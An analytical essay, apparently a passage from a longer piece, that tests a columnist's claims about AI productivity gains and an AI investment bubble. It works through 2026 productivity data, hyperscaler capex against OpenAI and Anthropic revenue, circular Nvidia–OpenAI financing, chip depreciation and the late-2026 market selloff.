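Productivity is growing in both countries he writes about. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that US output per hour outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent in that quarter. Annualised rates make a strong quarter look better because they project its growth over a full year. The rise over the whole year was 2.1 per cent, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics article *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and more than two-fifths of it came in those three months.

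British output per hour grew by 2.5 per cent over the same year. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles show in *Q3 2026* that output rose 2 per cent while hours worked fell by half a per cent. Again, more than half of the growth came in a single quarter. *Q3 2026* mentions a suggestion in the Financial Times that AI adoption may be part of the reason.

Generative AI may have raised British productivity, but growth since 2019 has been slow. Output per hour in the third quarter was 8.8 per cent above its 2019 average, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, gives an average of 1.3 per cent a year for 2009 to 2019, a decade that economists regard as dismal. A pandemic and an energy shock held back growth in the later period, so this comparison doesn't rule out an effect from AI. But one good year has not yet raised average growth since 2019 above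 the rate of the previous decade.

Measurement is another problem. Taylor heads productivity statistics at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which changed its method in 2026 because its survey had increasingly overestimated hours worked. The new method raised the estimate of annual growth between 2009 and 2019 by 0.6 percentage points, from 0.7 per cent.

AI's contribution could easily be smaller than that. If AI assists with a share *a* of work hours and reduces the time they would have taken by a fraction *s*, and people spend the saved time on equally useful work, output per hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *as*). The expert panel that Ferguson cites expects AI to assist with about 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030. If it saves a fifth of that time, productivity would be 3.7 per cent higher. That is less than half a point a year over the eight years from ChatGPT's release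 to 2030. A gain of that size would be worth a great deal of money, but an economist looking at quarterly figures could miss it completely.

AI also adds to output in ways that don't depend on workers becoming more efficient. Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026) reports that Grant Fitzner, the chief economist at the ONS, said AI-linked businesses had helped British computer programming to its fastest growth in three years. A company selling AI software adds to national output as soon as customers pay for it, whether or not the software helps them. American growth also includes a boom in data centre investment. A strong quarter is therefore weak evidence that AI's customers are getting more done.

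Orlowski's claim is therefore well supported if he means that national statistics show no huge leap in productivity caused by AI. Those statistics are much weaker evidence that nothing is happening, because a useful technology could produce similar figures in its first four years. Faster work in one department creates a queue in the next until somebody changes that department too.

Delay can't explain METR's first result, though, because that trial timed individual tasks, so the tools of early 2025 did fail, at least for those developers. Delay also can't explain a company's poor returns indefinitely. In IBM's survey, 85 per cent of the chief executives expected their large-scale AI efficiency projects to have paid off by 2027. If delay is the right explanation, productivity should rise faster in industries that adopted AI early than in similar ones that didn't, well before the national average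 moves much. Economists can start to check this when the ONS publishes the new figures by industry, which it plans to do in spring 2027.

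## Is the AI investment boom a bubble?

Useful projects had run into financial trouble before the Channel Tunnel. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, yet people kept using the lines for more than a century. The dotcom crash of 2000 ruined shareholders in much the same way, while the internet kept growing.

Orlowski thinks AI investment is a bubble and the technology is worth little. Someone who finds AI useful can still think investors have overpaid for it. Optimists such as Schmidt deny there is a bubble, because they expect revenue to catch up with the spending. In his 2023 Locus Online essay *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow takes the bubble for granted and asks whether it will leave anything useful behind.

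Orlowski himself compared the AI boom to cryptocurrency and the metaverse, which have left much less behind than the railways did. The comparison fits the mood, since companies announced metaverse strategies because their rivals had, but it fails on revenue because AI companies sell a service that people pay for every month. Meta's metaverse division lost more than $70 billion in about five years and never found many customers. Bitcoin has no earnings, so its price depends on what the next buyer will pay.

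The railway comparison makes AI investment look more durable than it is, because a railway cutting lasts a century while an AI chip may be worth little after six years. If the owners of today's data centres fail, their creditors will be left with buildings, power connections and a lot of ageing hardware.

### Spending and revenue

The first column below covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The figures up to 2025 are totals from their accounts and leave out some leased equipment. For 2026, the technology analyst Evans (2026) put their announced plans at $650 billion in February. By July the critic Ed Zitron put the figure above $765 billion, according to cnyes' *大空頭1.5萬字長文引爭論*, a Chinese summary of his essay. Nvidia makes most of the chips, and its financial year ends the following January. The revenue columns give the run rates that company executives reported for the end of each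 year, or the latest available for 2026.

| Year | Capex, four companies | Nvidia data-centre sales | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $150bn | $47.5bn | $2bn | $0.1bn |
| 2024 | $230bn | $115.2bn | $6bn | $1bn |
| 2025 | $375bn | $193.7bn | $20bn | $9bn |
| 2026 | $650bn to $765bn planned | $107.6bn in one quarter | $50bn | $68bn |

Both sides of the bubble debate can cite this table. The two AI companies' combined revenue has grown more than fiftyfold, while capex has grown four- or fivefold. But in dollars, annual capex is at least $500 billion higher, while the two companies' revenue is about $116 billion higher.

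Zitron, citing what he said were audited accounts, reports that OpenAI lost $5.1 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, and $38.5 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025. But he also puts its total spending in 2025 at $34 billion, which is only about $21 billion more than its revenue, so the rest of that year's loss must come from accounting items.

Most of Anthropic's reported losses come from accounting charges. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports a $42 billion loss for 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. In the first half of 2026 the company lost $80.7 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of this to the rising value of notes that convert into shares, so the loss was largely the result of investors valuing the company more highly. Its operating loss was $693 million, and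 its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

This is the best evidence against a bubble, but the next quarter's results complicate it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than in the whole first half. Even so, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, because it had to rent extra computing power at short notice. It has also committed to $895.4 billion of computing, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing very quickly.

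### Following the money round a loop

Orlowski quotes IBM's Ayal Steinberg, who called many AI deals "financial loops, not true indicators of growth". The best-known example dates from September 2025, when Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent. On those terms the money would have moved like this:

1. Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI for each gigawatt of data-centre capacity that OpenAI brings into use, up to $100 billion, and receives shares.
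2. OpenAI pays a cloud company such as Oracle to build and run the data centre.
3. Oracle buys the chips from Nvidia.
4. Nvidia records the chips as sales.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that a gigawatt brings the company about $35 billion of business. So Nvidia would have supplied less than a third of the money for its own sales, and somebody else would have had to find the other $25 billion, plus the cost of the building. That is a large discount in exchange for shares, and it does make demand look stronger than it is. It can't account for most of the demand. (In early 2026 Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI instead, without the ten instalments.)

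If OpenAI's subscribers pay the rest, the loop is a financing arrangement supported by real customers. But if the money comes from other investors and lenders, the sales will last only as long as they keep providing it. Zitron takes the second view, estimating that 70 per cent of the AI industry's revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic spending investors' money on computing.

In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia made $60.1 billion of its data-centre sales to the largest cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These companies can pay out of profits from advertising, shopping and office software. The other $47.5 billion came from industrial firms, other businesses and specialist AI clouds, and had nearly tripled in a year. Specialists such as CoreWeave buy chips and rent them out, so they have much less to fall back on if an AI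 company stops paying.

Anthropic's *S-1* describes similar ties. It says that "strategic business partners" hold most of the company's non-voting shares, and Amazon and Google are both investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But the buyers are still outside businesses, and the top five customers provide only about a quarter of revenue.

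There is a less obvious loop in reported profits. When an AI company raises money at a higher price, its existing shareholders can record a gain without selling anything. DSHR (2026) quotes an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of non-operating gains in the first quarter of 2026, much of it on paper, and that this raised total S&P 500 profits by about 12 per cent. The crypto comparison is a good one here, because the gain depends on what the last investor was willing to pay.

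### How long the chips have to last

Suppose the four companies spend $650 billion in a year, 60 per cent of it on chips and servers and 40 per cent on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. Investors want a 10 per cent return. An asset that costs C and lasts L years then has to earn 0.1C / (1 − 1.1^−L) a year. Dividing the total by the margin, meaning the share of revenue left after every cost except the data centres themselves, gives the yearly revenue that customers must provide:

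| Life of chips | Revenue needed at a 60% margin | Revenue needed at a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $312bn | $468bn |
| 4 years | $256bn | $384bn |
| 6 years | $200bn | $300bn |
| 8 years | $173bn | $259bn |

OpenAI and Anthropic together are earning about $118 billion a year, less than any figure in the table, which covers only one year's spending. If the companies spent the same amount every year on chips that last six years, by the sixth year they would need about $1.2 trillion annually at the higher margin.

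The comparison is somewhat unfair to the industry. Amazon's capex includes warehouses, Google sells its own AI services, and Meta uses AI to sell advertising, which isn't counted as AI revenue. Still, cutting the life of the chips from six years to three raises the bill by more than half, so the accounting dispute affects whether the boom can pay for itself.

Investors disagree about the useful life of AI chips. Michael Burry, who made his name betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that the big technology companies were extending it too far and would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that customers were still running chips it had shipped six years earlier at full capacity. Both could be right, because an old chip that runs all day may earn much less per hour once newer ones do the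 same work with less electricity.

### Cheaper models from China

Orlowski's argument about DeepSeek bears on the payback from AI investment because it concerns profit margins. He compares American AI companies to the makers of "gas guzzlers" in the 1970s, which nimbler Asian rivals outperformed. DeepSeek published a cost of about $5.6 million for one model, but that covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and failed experiments. OpenAI's Sam Altman has put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. DeepSeek was more efficient, but the gap was smaller than the difference between those two figures.

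The strongest public models in December 2026 are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind, so "out-performed" is an overstatement. Chinese developers also still need expensive hardware. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes the scrutiny Huang faces because some of Nvidia's most advanced chips ended up in China.

A slightly worse but much cheaper rival can still ruin a business plan, because many customers will never need the best model. Pressure on prices no longer comes only from China. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that on 1 December Amazon unveiled an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If competition pushes margins from 60 per cent to 40, the revenue needed to make the same profit rises by half.

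More efficient AI models haven't hurt chip sales so far. When DeepSeek's success became widely known in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, because investors assumed that efficient models would need fewer chips. But Nvidia's data-centre sales rose by two-thirds that year.

### The witnesses in the January column

Orlowski cites the Harvard economist Jason Furman as saying that American growth in the first half of 2025 was almost entirely due to "the AI bubble". Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of that growth, and that the rest of the economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent. The category includes ordinary office computers and software. Furman added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that growth elsewhere might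 have made up about half the loss. Imports also make the figure harder to interpret, because statisticians subtract imported chips when they calculate GDP.

So the figure doesn't show that the American economy would not have grown without AI. It does support Orlowski's worry about fragility, perhaps more than he realised, because capital spending adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent $650 billion every year, that spending would contribute nothing directly to growth.

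Orlowski's claim that OpenAI executives were "fishing for government bailouts" has a basis, though "government support" would have been fairer than "government bailouts". On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop" that would guarantee loans for chips. She withdrew the word within hours, and Altman said the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. A loan guarantee is not a bailout, which rescues a company already in trouble, but it would have left taxpayers with part of the risk. OpenAI had also asked the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

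The investors are a mixed bag:

- **Burry** bet against two companies, Nvidia and Palantir, rather than "the market". Filings valued the shares underlying his options at about $1.1 billion, but an option costs much less than the shares it covers. He said the Palantir ones had cost $9.2 million.
- **Peter Thiel's fund** sold its whole Nvidia holding, worth roughly $100 million, in the third quarter of 2025. He gave no public reason. It looks a shrewd sale now.
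- **SoftBank** sold $5.8 billion of Nvidia shares in October 2025 to help pay for other investments, above all in OpenAI. Its chairman, Masayoshi Son, said he had not wanted to sell a single share.

Son was moving money from one AI company to a riskier one, which is evidence against Orlowski's reading. The Associated Press reports that SoftBank's shares swung from a 15 per cent gain to a 7 per cent loss on 4 December 2026 after bad news about OpenAI.

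Orlowski gives no source for "20 per cent of US wealth tied up in the bubble", though he may have had the stock market in mind. Doctorow (2025), in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, agreed with a student who said that seven AI companies made up a third of the stock market. A third of the market was worth about $20 trillion in late 2025, when American households had a net worth of roughly $180 trillion. That is 11 per cent of household wealth, and less if foreign-owned shares are excluded. To reach 20 per cent, Orlowski would have to count many companies that have little to do with AI.

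### Did it burst in 2026?

The word "bursting" appeared in the title of Orlowski's July 2024 episode of Bubble Trouble, but the programme's summary doesn't attribute it to him, so he may not have chosen it. In late 2025 he wrote on his website that the bubble "now appears to be bursting". In the January column, he forecast that it would "almost certainly burst" in 2026. In February The Daily Sceptic still described AI as "a bubble waiting to burst", which is hard to reconcile with what he had written in late 2025.

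Like Orlowski, Marcus expected the bubble to collapse in 2026, though he didn't know whether it would happen suddenly or gradually. In *The AI bubble is all over now, baby*, he reasoned, much as Orlowski did, that unreliable systems can earn only limited profits. Marcus suggested September 2025 as the peak, but Nvidia's shares reached their record more than a year later, on 6 October 2026.

Share prices then collapsed. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that by 20 November Nvidia had fallen 47.5 per cent, losing more than $2.5 trillion of market value. The technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen 17.9 per cent and the S&P 500 11.6 per cent. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, reports that this was Nvidia's longest losing streak since 2008.

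Some of the causes of the market falls had little to do with whether AI is worth the money. Huang admitted an affair, and American intelligence agencies had reportedly identified the woman as a Chinese asset. He left as chief executive and has since returned. US regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounts, though nobody has said publicly which practices concern them. *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week* (Rahman, 2026) also describes a fall after the midterm elections, when investors feared that the winning Democrats would slow data-centre construction, a fear that makes sense only if people still want to build the data centres.

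The news on 4 December fits Orlowski's argument much better. OpenAI's run-rate revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20 per cent below its target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Shares in Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI, fell 9.5 per cent that day, and CoreWeave's fell 12.2 per cent. But Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 4.1 per cent the same day. It also quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who thought customers were probably switching suppliers rather than giving up on AI.

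The January column doesn't define a burst, so any test is partly a matter of choice. A reasonable test would be whether share prices fall far and stay down, AI companies can't raise money, and companies cut capital spending. After the dotcom peak in March 2000, the Nasdaq lost 78 per cent in two and a half years. On 4 December 2026 the Nasdaq was still about 4 per cent higher than at the end of 2025, and the S&P 500 was about 7 per cent higher.

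Funding had become harder to get but was still available. Bomey mentions tightening credit, yet Anthropic completed the largest share flotation in history on 19 November. The company raised its money by selling shares at $83. They reached $115.10 within hours and closed the following day at $88.91, leaving investors who had bought at the peak with losses.

Capital spending had not started to fall. Nvidia reported data-centre sales 110 per cent higher than a year earlier, and it forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, up from $115.8 billion. Its commitments to suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, which will be a serious problem if its customers decide to buy less.

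Share valuations don't show whether the AI boom is a bubble. INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* warns that American shares are in their sixth period above 30 times their average earnings over ten years, and that the previous three ended with falls of 20 to 33 per cent. However, one of those falls came from a pandemic, which no valuation ratio could have predicted. Nvidia peaked at roughly 20 times its current annual profit, whereas Cisco, which sold equipment to the dotcom companies, traded at more than 100 times. By 20 November Nvidia's ratio had fallen to about 11, which is cheap if the profits last. But those profits come from its customers' capital spending, so they could shrink very quickly.

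Wall Street was also split. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that Capital Economics thought the falls "have further to run", while Goldman Sachs was still forecasting 8,700 for the S&P 500. That would be a 19 per cent rise from the index's level on 4 December.

With four weeks of the year left, AI shares had crashed but the investment boom had not ended. Orlowski's forecast had not come true, though it looked far better than it had on 6 October.
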